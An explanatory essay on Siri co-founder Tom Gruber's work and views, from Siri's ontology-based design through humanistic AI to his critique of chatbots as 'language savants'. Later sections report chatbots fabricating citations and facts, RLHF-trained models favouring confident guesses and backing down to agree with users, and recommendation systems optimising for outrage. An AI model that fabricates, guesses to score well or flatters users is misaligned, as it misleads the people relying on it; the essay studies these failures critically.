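# Tom Gruber on Siri, conversational assistants and large language models

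## What Siri was built to do and what Gruber expected of assistants, 2007–2022

Tom Gruber is a computer scientist and product designer who co-founded Siri, the company behind the voice assistant on Apple's devices. He studied computer science and psychology at Loyola University in New Orleans, earned a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts and then did research at Stanford for five years, according to Willamette Week's February 2020 profile, *The Father of Siri Has Grown Wary of the Artificial Intelligence*. His field at Stanford was ontology engineering, which involves writing formal descriptions of the things in a domain and the relations among them. His TEDxBeaconStreet speaker biography lists several internet products he founded or designed before Siri, including a travel site where people shared their experiences. He started Siri in 2007 with Dag Kittlaus, who came from the mobile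 phone industry, and Adam Cheyer, an engineer at the research institute SRI International. Gruber was chief technology officer and head of design. Apple bought the company in 2010, and he led a group there that prototyped new Siri features until he left in 2018 to advise companies under the name Humanistic AI.

### The small screen and the "do engine"

By 2007 the web offered maps, restaurant reviews, ticket sales and hotel bookings, nearly all designed for a large screen and a keyboard. The first iPhone put the same services on a small touchscreen. *Intelligent UI*, an undated page on Gruber's website, lists three difficulties for the user: knowing which tool to use, working it by tapping and typing, and combining the results from different tools by hand. Siri's founders wanted software to handle all three, so that the user only had to state the goal in ordinary speech.

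In *Siri creator Tom Gruber on the future of humanistic AI*, an undated Business Age interview, Gruber said the founders were inspired by the Knowledge Navigator, a concept video that Apple had made twenty years earlier, in 1987. Weber describes the video in *Secrets of Siri*, a history for the Computer History Museum. A professor plans his day on a touch-screen tablet while an animated assistant in a bow tie tracks down a colleague and fends off calls from the professor's mother.

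Gruber thought the timing was right by 2007. In his keynote *Big Think Small Screen*, given in January 2010, a week before Siri's release, he described a "perfect storm" of trends (Gruber, 2010). Small companies could now rent large amounts of computing power for a fraction of a second at a time. Mobile networks had become fast enough to carry speech to a data centre and an answer back, and phones had microphones and could detect their location. Programs could also draw on more than 1,600 public APIs (interfaces through which one company's software can use another company's service). The founders also had a research base, which Bianca Bosker, in a January 2013 history of Siri for HuffPost, traced to CALO, a $150 million project that the US Defense Department funded at SRI and other laboratories to build an office assistant that could learn. Cheyer had worked on joining CALO's many components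 into one system.

Siri's founders called their product a "do engine" because it would carry out a task instead of returning pages to read, as a search engine does. Gruber's term was "virtual personal assistant". Gruber (2009), in *Siri*, the abstract of a June 2009 talk, defines this as software that helps people get things done, takes requests in conversation, gets to know its user, acts on the user's behalf and improves with time. The definition is a demanding but useful standard for everything that came later, because the first Siri met some parts of it much better than others.

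The business plan was based on the same distinction. Search engines earned money from advertisers who hoped for a sale. Weber reports, from an interview with the early investor Gary Morgenthaler, that Siri planned to complete the sale and take a commission, and that a hotel could afford to pay far more for a booking than for an advertisement.

### One restaurant booking, step by step

*Intelligent UI* gives a simple example: a user asks Siri to book a good Italian restaurant near work.

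The phone did little more than record the words and send the audio to Siri's servers, where speech recognition software from Nuance turned it into text. The recogniser worked alongside Siri's data about each subject. In the 2010 keynote Gruber asked where he could see *Avatar* in 3-D IMAX, and pointed out that the text came back with the proper names and capitals intact.

Users could also type their requests, with help from what Gruber calls semantic autocomplete. Siri's suggestions came from a predictive model of what a person *could* say in the subjects, or domains, it covered, rather than from other people's queries, as in a search box. The model's suggestions were filled in with examples from the user's own data. After the word "Italian", such a model can suggest a place or a time as the next part of the request. The feature saved typing, and users also learned from it what Siri could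 handle, which mattered because Siri covered a large but limited set of domains.

Siri next interpreted the request by matching its words against models of real things, whereas older systems typically worked out the grammar of a sentence first. In an example from HuffPost, "thriller" in a request about films pointed straight to a genre. In the restaurant request, "Italian" is a type of cuisine, "good" calls for a rating and "book" signals a reservation. Understanding "near work" requires personal information, which Siri could get from the user's contacts and places. It also had to recognise millions of names of people, businesses and locations, many of them ambiguous. Cheyer's example, in Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri*, was "the Giants", which could mean a football team, a baseball team or some very tall people.

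An active ontology held all this together. An ordinary ontology only describes things, such as a restaurant's address, cuisine and price range, and a separate program reasons over those facts. In an active ontology, the description also does the processing. The technique appears in Apple's patent *Method and apparatus for building an intelligent automated assistant*, which dates back to a provisional filing in September 2005, before Gruber joined the others. Each concept in the model has rules that pair a condition with an action. When an incoming fact meets the condition, the action runs, and the concept can pass its result along a channel to related concepts. Channels can carry probabilities and requirements. In the patent's example, a film listing has a mandatory link to a geographical area, so a request for action films is incomplete until the user supplies a place. A restaurant booking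 would likewise be incomplete without a time and the number of diners.

Once the request was complete, Siri had to choose which services to call, a step known as service orchestration. Gruber is a named inventor on the patent for it, *Service orchestration for intelligent automated assistant* (Cheyer, Guzzoni and colleagues, 2014). The system links the user's intent to a task flow, a sequence of steps for that kind of task, then picks out the details that matter and calls only the services that can use them. For the restaurant, Yelp could supply reviews, Maps the distance from the office and OpenTable an available table. Siri then had to merge the results. Gruber told his 2010 audience that the same restaurant may look different in two databases, and that Siri had to match the entries before it could combine the information from each service.

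In Loflin and Agrawal's *The evolution of humanistic AI*, an undated interview from after 2022, Gruber said one such query involved seven or eight API calls. He had spoken of "four or five sources" during the 2010 keynote, but the higher figure fits what he showed on stage. HuffPost counted eight services behind his request for a romantic Italian place near his office: Citysearch, Gayot, Yelp, Yahoo! Local, AllMenus.com, Google Maps, BooRah and OpenTable. The whole process took a second or two.

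The demonstration was slightly less seamless than the example on Gruber's website. Siri answered the request for a romantic restaurant with a list of options and reasons for each. To reserve a table, Gruber made a separate request that gave the restaurant, city, time and number of diners, then confirmed it with a click. Siri removed the need to move between websites, but the user still chose the restaurant and approved the transaction.

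### Limits of the design and limits of the product

Gruber said in the interview with Loflin and Agrawal that Siri ran on "explicit reasoning" and a lot of deliberate engineering. (Willamette Week's description of Siri as a collection of neural networks does not fit the original system.) People had to write down what it means to go to a film or have a meal out, and Siri had no comparable model of anything they left out. HuffPost reports that the founders saw virtually no limit to the routine transactions Siri could automate, since any web service with an API could in principle plug in. That is plausible for a second review site, which fits into the existing restaurant model, but a new kind of task takes more work because somebody has to build the model first.

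Gruber acknowledged in the same interview that conversations with Siri were short. They went roughly as far as an exchange in the 2010 keynote, in which he asked what was happening at the weekend, followed up with "How about San Francisco?", and Siri kept the dates and changed the city. Swapping one detail in a known type of request is a modest form of dialogue, but few people had seen even that on a phone. He told the audience that Siri was "still just a computer" despite the artificial intelligence behind it, and that both its speech recognition and its interpretation were often wrong.

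Other limits came after the sale to Apple. The 2010 app connected to 42 web services and could buy tickets, reserve a table and call a taxi. According to HuffPost, Apple disconnected most of those services before it launched Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and restaurant reservations did not return until 2012. Industry insiders told Bosker that, because of Apple's size, agreements with dozens of partners took a long time and involved many lawyers. Apple also added a spoken voice, more languages, the capacity to serve millions of people, and access to the phone's calendar, email and other tools.

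The sharpest complaints about this trade came from people other than Gruber. Morgenthaler told Bosker in 2013 that the slow progress had disappointed the original team. Norman Winarsky, who ran SRI's ventures arm and sat on Siri's board, made a different criticism around 2018. Purtill's *A Siri creator is surprised by how much Siri still can't do* reports him saying that the plan had been to start with travel and entertainment, learn that area flawlessly and expand from there, but that Apple launched an assistant for every part of life at once. Weber concludes that Apple built only part of the vision.

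Gruber's remarks are warmer. He told Business Age that Siri reached its scale only because Apple bought it, and that the founders chose to work with Steve Jobs because they shared his priorities. In Endava's *How can we ethically use data to put AI to good work?*, an undated podcast from before ChatGPT, he said the team needed a reminders app "to complete the vision of Siri", so it asked Apple to build Reminders.

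Apple was not responsible for every gap between what Siri's founders imagined and what users got. The best-known example is the traveller whose flight is cancelled and whose assistant has already found another route. HuffPost notes that Siri's creators planned this feature but never implemented it. The ability to learn a user's tastes was also mostly still to be developed. In the 2010 keynote Gruber said that Siri could "start to learn your world", and he expected it to infer preferences from examples, much as the music service Pandora did. Apple removed real abilities to act, but the parts of the 2009 definition about knowing the user and improving with time were largely unbuilt when it took over. Connecting many services reliably was also hard for anyone.

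### Personal memory and humanistic AI

Gruber's next public forecast centred on knowing the user. In a TED talk in Vancouver in April 2017, while still at Apple, he introduced the phrase "humanistic AI". *How AI Can Enhance Our Memory, Work, and Social Lives* (Gruber, 2017) defines this as AI "designed to meet human needs by collaborating and augmenting people". He contrasted it with AI that automates what people do and competes with them. The idea clearly draws on the work of Doug Engelbart, the SRI researcher who argued in the 1960s that computers should extend human abilities. Weber describes both Gruber and Cheyer as great admirers of Engelbart's work.

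Gruber presented Siri as a case of humanistic AI. His example was a friend, Daniel, who is blind and quadriplegic and used Siri to manage his own email, texts and calls without going through his caregivers. He also described a cancer classifier that was less accurate than a human pathologist. The software was better at spotting difficult cases but worse at rejecting false alarms. Together they reached 99.5 percent accuracy and eliminated 85 percent of the errors the pathologist would have made alone. Going by those two figures, the pathologist was already right about 97 percent of the time, so the absolute gain was around three percentage points, which is still a lot of patients in cancer diagnosis.

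Gruber forecast an AI that would enhance human memory. It would have read everything its user had read and would keep track of everyone the user had met, including how to pronounce their names and what was said in their last conversation. It could also record meals, pills and sleepless nights, so that people could work out what made them ill. He called this enhancement inevitable, arguing that the data already existed in people's digital lives and machines were learning to make sense of it, but he would not say when it would come or on what kind of device.

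Two years later, in *What Can AI Do for Humanity?*, a keynote in Seoul, Gruber (2019) was more specific about the mechanism. He describes software that indexes whatever a person reads, watches or hears by name, time, place and topic, so that a vague request can be enough to find it. He had once half-remembered a talk involving a woman, a chicken and a laser. That description is too vague for a search of the whole web, but it probably matches only one item in a single person's history. This is a good argument, and it meant that personal memory software did not require AI that could follow a plot or hold a long conversation.

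MacRumors' *Apple AI Expert Says Computers Should Augment Human Capabilities* covered the TED talk the day Gruber gave it, and one reader soon objected that people forget things for good reason, since total recall of everyone they had met would bring sadness and chaos. Gruber had partly anticipated this in the talk, where he insisted that a personal memory must be private and very secure, and that its owner must choose what it keeps. These conditions protect the owner more than the friends and colleagues whose family details and conversations are recorded without their having a choice.

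### "Big Brother" and "Big Mother"

The same TED conference also turned Gruber's attention to harm. He met Tristan Harris there, according to *Humanistic AI*, a page on Gruber's website. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the damage done by social media, and Gruber drew heavily on the center's material in his talks from 2019 onward.

His argument depends on the idea of an objective function, the measure that scores how well an AI model is doing. Training adjusts the model to raise that score. Because a computer has to be able to calculate the measure, it is nearly always a stand-in for what people want. In the Seoul keynote Gruber said that social media companies trained their recommendation systems on three such measures: time on the site, clicks on advertisements, and actions that draw in other users. The score left out effects on mental health and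 public debate, which are hard to quantify. From billions of people, the systems learned what holds human attention, including outrage, gossip and the need for approval. This could happen without anyone intending it. Gruber told Willamette Week in 2020 that he was willing to assume good intentions at Facebook, and he called the harm "an unintended consequence".

One of Gruber's examples of this process is Facebook, which set out in 2017 to get more people into groups and trained its recommendations to do that. More people joined, but new mothers who joined a parenting group then received suggestions for anti-vaccine groups. Facebook later patched that particular fault.

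Some of his other evidence is weaker. He said that about 20 percent of web pages on whether the Earth is flat claim that it is, compared with 90 percent of the videos YouTube recommended on the question. But people who make videos about a flat Earth may be more likely to believe in one than people who write web pages about it, so the gap does not isolate the effect of YouTube's algorithm. He also cited a large study of American adolescents in which depression rose with time on social media. This is a correlation, and Gruber was careful to say only that social media "just might be contributing".

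In December 2020 he gave a shorter version of the argument at the online conference TechfestNW. In *What AI and Big Data Can Do for Humanity*, Gruber (2020) calls the recommendation system an "empty-headed idiot savant" that is brilliant at steering attention but cannot tell whether the content is true, false or harmful.

His remedy was to change the training objective, so that an AI would be scored on how well the person and the machine together do something the person wants to do. He had worked this way as early as 1983, when he built a program that predicted the words of people who could not speak, and judged it by how quickly user and program could produce a sentence together. In Seoul he contrasted "Big Brother", George Orwell's term, which he used for AI that watches people in order to control them, with "Big Mother", AI that would use knowledge of the same weaknesses to nurture people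 and nudge them towards better health. He repeated the image in the undated Business Age interview, much of which also appeared in Business Chief (Matthews, *What does Siri co-founder think about the future of AI?*, also undated). His examples included assistants that help patients take the right pills, and a company called Mindstrong, whose models looked for signs of an approaching mental breakdown in the way people typed and scrolled on their phones.

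Big Mother depends on having the right objective, because by Gruber's own account it uses the same technology and the same intimate data as Big Brother. He admitted that wellbeing is harder to measure than clicks, and any measure of it will be another proxy that a powerful system can satisfy in ways nobody wanted. The Facebook groups began with a well-meant goal too. Someone must also pay for Big Mother, and in Seoul Gruber proposed a "double bottom line", in which companies reward staff for human benefit as well as profit. This needs executives who will accept it when the two conflict. In the Endava podcast he put more emphasis on accountability, and compared social media companies to an oil industry that does not have to answer for its pollution. He rejected the excuse that their AI was not good enough to catch misinformation, since they had the money and the people to improve it.

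The podcast includes an early comment by Gruber on large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. He called OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA "astonishingly good" at completing a written thought. He worried that if only five companies on Earth could afford to build such models, a Silicon Valley bubble would end up representing the rest of the world. He thought that training on the public web limited this danger for the time being, but expected harder questions about ownership once companies trained them on private data such as health records.

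## Gruber's response to ChatGPT: fluent language without knowledge of truth, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. Gruber (2023) gave this kind of system a name in *Language Savants*, a short speech to a group of chief executives. He described chatbots as brilliant with language but ignorant of whether what they produce is true. He had used almost the same phrase in 2020 for social media recommendation systems. His website dates the speech to early 2023, and he almost certainly gave it after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, because he refers to the model.

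### The language savant

Gruber began with the new systems' strengths. He thought that Siri had made a good start on its founders' vision, but that ChatGPT was far better at conversation. He compared it to a personal assistant who had read a million lifetimes' worth of text, spoke more than 100 languages and wrote as well as a college graduate, at least in written tests. GPT-4, he said, could pass the law exam at the first attempt without studying, although its training was arguably a form of study. He expected very wide effects because so many jobs consist of reading and writing, and software can reach anyone with an internet connection.

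The weakness of a language savant, in Gruber's words, is that it "has no idea what is true or false", or even why it produces the answers it does. The original Siri had a narrow range, but the restaurants it listed came from databases of real ones. A chatbot working from its training alone will discuss any subject without such a database to draw on.

Gruber called the result BS rather than lying, because a liar has to know the truth to hide it, whereas the chatbot "does not know and does not care". He also said the problem was inherent in how the technology is built. If he was right, better training could make chatbots more fluent and more useful without making them much more truthful.

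### Cheap fabrication and social trust

The same fluency makes fabrication easy. Gruber described chatbots as already superhuman at impersonation, misinformation and fraud, and worried about what would happen once a lot of the wrong people had them. He listed many things that depend on trust. Buyers need to believe that goods are what the seller claims, and readers need some way to tell journalism from propaganda. He also included elections, honest government, organised religion, and people's dealings with their doctors and lawyers.

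In the speech, Gruber moves quickly from the fact that anyone can fabricate text to the fear that nobody will be able to believe anything on a screen. People trust a bank or a newspaper because of its reputation, the law and their ability to check with someone else, not only because its prose is hard to imitate. Easy forgery could make an established source more valuable. Gruber's worry is more convincing where those safeguards are weak, as with a stranger's message or an unfamiliar website.

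Some of the damage is measurable in the legal profession. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier. The count excludes fabrications that nobody caught. In one case, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Gruber was thinking of malicious users, though, and a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case is more likely to be careless than fraudulent, since any judge can check the citation.

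Gruber made a related complaint in a May 2023 interview with the broadcaster ABC, calling the public release of chatbots "a human trial without consent". He also said the pace of progress had surprised him. The comparison with a medical trial applies less well to people who opened a ChatGPT account, since they chose to use it, than to others, such as the teachers who had to mark essays written by chatbots and the people whom fraudsters could now target more cheaply.

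By then he had signed the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published in March 2023. The letter called for AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, publicly and verifiably, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. The institute added that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so Gruber's signature shows that he supported a pause but not that he agreed with every argument for one.

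More than 30,000 people signed, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Even a successful pause would have done little about the danger Gruber stressed most, because it would have left existing chatbots in service, and he thought they were already superhuman at fraud.

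### How next-word training produces false statements

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. During training, its developers run it through an enormous amount of writing and adjust it so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Gruber explained this process to the ABC as a card game. Nothing in the process labels a sentence as true or false, and a true sentence has an advantage only if people tend to write it more often than the false alternatives.

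Dates of birth illustrate the problem. Einstein's appears in so many texts that the correct date is by far the most likely continuation. For an obscure person, the model has still learned that a date belongs in that position, but it has almost no basis for choosing one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

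Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and their explanation is mathematical. They compare writing a statement with the easier job of marking one. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and that the model sorts them by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The paper proves that, approximately:

*rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes*

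The exact version subtracts two more terms. One is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The other measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which ordinary training tends to keep small. When there is no pattern to learn, sorting is little better than guessing and the bound is high. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

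Gruber was therefore right that the basic training produces falsehoods. His card game is a weaker explanation of why, since the proof does not depend on generating words one at a time. Kalai and colleagues observe that people also speak one word at a time. The errors come from fitting a model to the whole distribution of language, which includes many facts that are too rare to learn.

### Human ratings and the reward for guessing

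The card game also leaves out a stage of training that ChatGPT had already been through when Gruber gave the interview. Carpenter (2023), in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*, describes how the language model GPT-4 is turned into the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank possible answers and the developer retrains the model on their preferences. ChatGPT's answers therefore reflected what human raters had approved of as well as what usually comes next in a text.

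Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that that stage reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters cannot check everything, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, showed that its stated probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Gruber had the concepts to explain this, since a rater's approval is a stand-in for what people want, much like the clicks that social media companies trained on.

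Exam-style scoring adds to the problem. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, the guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and "I don't know" would score higher.

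Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

They therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer only from a small database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate, although it would be of limited use. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two results are compatible in practice, because a model that cannot answer every question can still decline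 some. How often it declines depends largely on what its developers reward, so the problem is less inherent than Gruber supposed.

### Fabrication rates in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots still fabricate a great deal when asked hard questions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and outside programming the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A separate AI system looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. By this measure, the hallucination rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 60.0 percent without web search and 30.2 percent with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the figures were 53.8 and 38.2 percent.

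The researchers chose obscure material on purpose and counted a true statement with the wrong citation as a failure, so these numbers do not mean that a third of what a chatbot tells an ordinary user is false. They also mention an easier test of long answers, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a failure rate of around 1 percent even without search.

On questions about research papers, Opus 4.5 cited references that failed the check 38.6 percent of the time without search and 7.0 percent with it. Search made less difference to whether its claims matched the content of the source, and 29.5 percent still did not match when it used search. A reader who only confirms that a cited paper exists will miss most of these mismatches.

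Progress has also been uneven. When programmers ask for code, models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can then publish a harmful package under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, while the best model in a 2024 study invented 3.6 percent. Several of the five were small or older models, so the comparison may understate what the strongest systems can do.

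The evidence on uncertainty is more damaging to Gruber's claim that a chatbot has no idea what is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research in which larger models estimated fairly accurately how likely they were to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers invented for the study. The models did worse on real but obscure ones, perhaps because slight exposure to them in the training data was enough to prompt a guess.

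Models vary enormously in whether they act on such signals. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that the benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In June 2026 the rate was 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 86 percent for GPT-5.5. By November, Voss reports, an unreleased Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had reached 4.2 percent while getting at least 45 percent of the questions right. If the definition was unchanged, it gave false answers to no more than about 2.3 percent of all the questions. Abstaining is easier on short factual questions than in a long legal memo, but a system with no sense of the limits of its knowledge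 could not have produced that score.

### The argument over "bullshit"

Gruber used "BS" informally, but philosophers have since defended the word as a precise description. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow took it from Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone indifferent to whether a statement is true. In a June 2024 article, they argued that ChatGPT fits this definition whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, its design suggests that they are to sound like a person. They called its output at least "soft" bullshit and reserved "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker also means to mislead people about their aims.

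They disliked the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that a chatbot misperceives the world and that connecting it to real sources would fix the problem. They thought this approach had largely failed, since the sources would only make the chatbot sound more convincing. The HalluHard results only partly support this view, because search removed most of the false references but left many false descriptions of real ones.

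*On Chat AI and BS*, a KMWorld reply to the Glasgow philosophers, argues that a used-car salesman who invents a story about new brake linings can still tell inventing from reporting, while a language model cannot. It objects that a model therefore cannot disregard the truth, because that requires being able to take truth into account. The objection also applies to Gruber, who said that chatbots do not know what is true and do not care.

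But the reply assumes that models have no information about whether they are right, and the evidence on calibration makes that doubtful. A model that has a usable estimate of its own error rate but answers confidently anyway is rather like the salesman. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index of indifference to truth and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made such behaviour significantly worse. "BS" is therefore a fair name for what many chatbots do, but developers can strengthen or weaken this behaviour, which Gruber treated as inherent to chatbots.

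Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that chatbots are untrustworthy even if they are usually right. His example is a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable but not safe, because it could easily have failed. He argues that knowledge also requires safety. Someone who believes a lottery ticket has lost just because the odds were long is almost certainly right but does not know it, while someone who reads the result in a good newspaper does. Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the parachute because it is generally accurate but indifferent to truth, so it can produce a falsehood at any time. People cannot gain knowledge by simply trusting it, although they can still gain knowledge with its help if they check its answers.

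Part of his evidence for indifference is that chatbots immediately withdraw a false statement when a user challenges them. That is weak evidence, since human raters favour answers that agree with them, and a chatbot trained on their ratings may also give way when it was right. The parachute comparison is stronger. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best score was 92.4 percent, so even the top model was not consistently right on all of them. Safety may still vary from one question to another. A model that gives Einstein's birthday correctly every time is not much like a faulty parachute on that point, and Pritchard accepts that developers could in principle make AI safe enough to trust as people trust a good instrument.

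### Mathematics and the 2023 forecast

The summary above the speech on Gruber's website describes chatbots as geniuses at language play and "idiotic in other realms of intelligence". The second part of that description now looks wrong. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Neither result could have been achieved just by fluently imitating how mathematicians write.

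A much simpler example from Kalai and colleagues suggests how language ability can turn into something more. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives the word in chunks rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Working in steps also helps in mathematics, where a person or a program can check each step. But a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, which helps explain how AI could prove famous theorems and still invent court cases in the same year.

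Gruber's forecast in the speech was much better than the summary. He said that more computing power and data kept making the models more capable, with no end in sight, and that they would solve problems humans could not. He predicted that "in another iteration" they would know more and think through more options than any person who had ever lived. It took several iterations, but he was largely right about mathematics. He made this forecast when he also thought chatbots could not tell true from false.

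He added at once that he had not said they would be wiser, or would make decisions that were good for people. He argued that getting them to do so was an unsolved problem that required research breakthroughs and agreement on which human benefits to pursue and who should receive them. Mathematicians have since faced a version of this question. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration of September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that companies were treating solutions as the goal when the point of mathematics is understanding.

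## Assistants as collaborators and social partners, 2024–2025

Gruber used chatbots heavily, though he thought they could not tell true from false. From 2024 his talks were increasingly about how other people should work with them.

### A team to manage

In *AI, Big Data, and Humanity in 2024*, a February keynote in Amsterdam, Gruber (2024) warned his audience not to treat a chatbot as a search engine. A chatbot's strength is language, so it is especially useful for working on text the user supplies. He had given ChatGPT a 300-page paper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and got what he considered a fabulous summary in about a minute. He could then ask about anything in the paper, such as why protein folding matters.

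His example of what goes wrong came from preparing the same talk. He asked ChatGPT what made GPT-4 better than earlier models, and it listed making music sixth among ten abilities. Gruber knew this was false because he had co-founded a music technology company, LifeScore. When he pasted the claim back and asked what evidence supported it, ChatGPT replied that there was none.

Asking a chatbot for evidence is a good habit but a weak test, because chatbots also tend to back down when they are right. Gruber admitted that he would have believed the claim without his expertise. To check it, someone without that expertise has to open a source and read the relevant passage.

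He developed the advice in a webinar for IDEO U, the design firm IDEO's online school. The *Media + Press* page on his website dates the webinar to June 2024. IDEO U's summary, also titled *Humanistic AI*, was partly produced by generative AI, so its wording is not necessarily his. According to the summary, he thinks of AI as a team of agents rather than an oracle, and compares the user's job to mentoring students or leading a creative team, where people contradict each other and somebody has to reconcile their views. He suggested giving the AI roles, such as a sceptic or a creative. Thinking of AI as a teammate was not unusual by then, and Abrahams, Utley and Gohar (2024) had drawn the same contrast with an oracle in March.

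Asking a model to act as a sceptic is useful because a request for objections produces different text from a request for a draft. But the same model plays both roles, so they are not independent, and a fact missing from the training data is missing for both. A model told to find faults may also invent some. The technique is probably better at exposing gaps in an argument than at establishing facts.

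Gruber often compares AI to glasses, which improve people's sight without replacing their eyes. In Amsterdam he used the term "augmented cognition" for technology that would do the same for thinking. IDEO U quotes him as saying that AI could make people better "not by replacing us in the chair, but by sitting with us".

The comparison to glasses fits the AlphaFold summary, which gave him a quick way into a very long paper. It fits less well with another use he described in Amsterdam, an AI that watches a person's digital life, remembers it and advises on what deserves attention. Glasses sharpen what the wearer has already chosen to look at. A person who lets software make that choice gives up some of the judgment that augmentation is supposed to protect.

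### Augmentation, automation and young workers

Gruber presented the effect of AI on jobs as partly a matter of choice. The summary of his November 2024 keynote in Auckland (Gruber, 2024, *From Siri to AI Agents and Beyond*) describes automation and augmentation as strategies that organisations can choose between. He was less reassuring in his 2023 speech on language savants, where he said that capital, which pays for computing power and data, could be used to "displace labor at scale". He also told Business Age that companies pursuing machine intelligence for its own sake often end up competing with people for jobs, and that some of them make money this way. An employer who prefers augmentation may therefore have to compete with others who do not.

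LifeScore shows how close the two strategies can be. Gruber said in Amsterdam that AI tools had raised his team's productivity by 50 percent overnight. A company with that gain can produce 50 percent more with the same staff, or the same amount with a third fewer people. The software is the same in both cases, and what happens to the staff depends largely on how much more the company can sell, whatever the software's designer intended.

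In *Anxiety and Opportunity for College Graduates of 2025*, a commencement address at Loyola in May 2025, Gruber (2025) predicted that AI would soon be able to automate much of what new graduates traditionally did. He also predicted that knowing things would lose market value as AI became "a reliable source of specialized knowledge". This forecast is surprising because two years earlier he had called the technology's unreliability inherent.

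He argued that the graduates' advantage would be their ability to manage AI. Good managers can delegate a task because they already know how to do it, and knowing the subject helps them spot errors. He gave the example of a communications graduate who might once have written a brand's material one piece at a time. She could instead direct AI to research trends and generate ideas, then judge which ideas suited the brand and how an audience would feel about them.

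That is sensible advice for the class of 2025, most of whom started university before ChatGPT existed, but it is harder to see how it would work for their successors. If people need to know the work to manage AI, and AI does the work beginners used to learn from, fewer people will develop the judgment to manage it. Gruber had already noticed this pattern in call centres, saying in 2024 that AI was replacing entry-level staff while senior people remained essential.

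Employment data from 2025 fit this concern better than they fit a general loss of jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. So a company could keep all its staff, truthfully describe its use of AI as augmentation and still leave young applicants worse off. The study was observational, though, and employers in some of the exposed occupations may have cut hiring for other reasons.

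The same paper gives Gruber's distinction some support, because the decline in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where AI was more likely to automate work than to augment it. But whether AI automates or augments work depends much more on the occupation than on the good intentions of employers or designers.

### People's attachment to chatbots

In the undated interview with Loflin and Agrawal, Gruber said the biggest shift since 2022 was that "people relate to AI as a social partner, not just a tool". He thought this created opportunities for large-scale mental health support, but also risks of over-attachment and misunderstanding.

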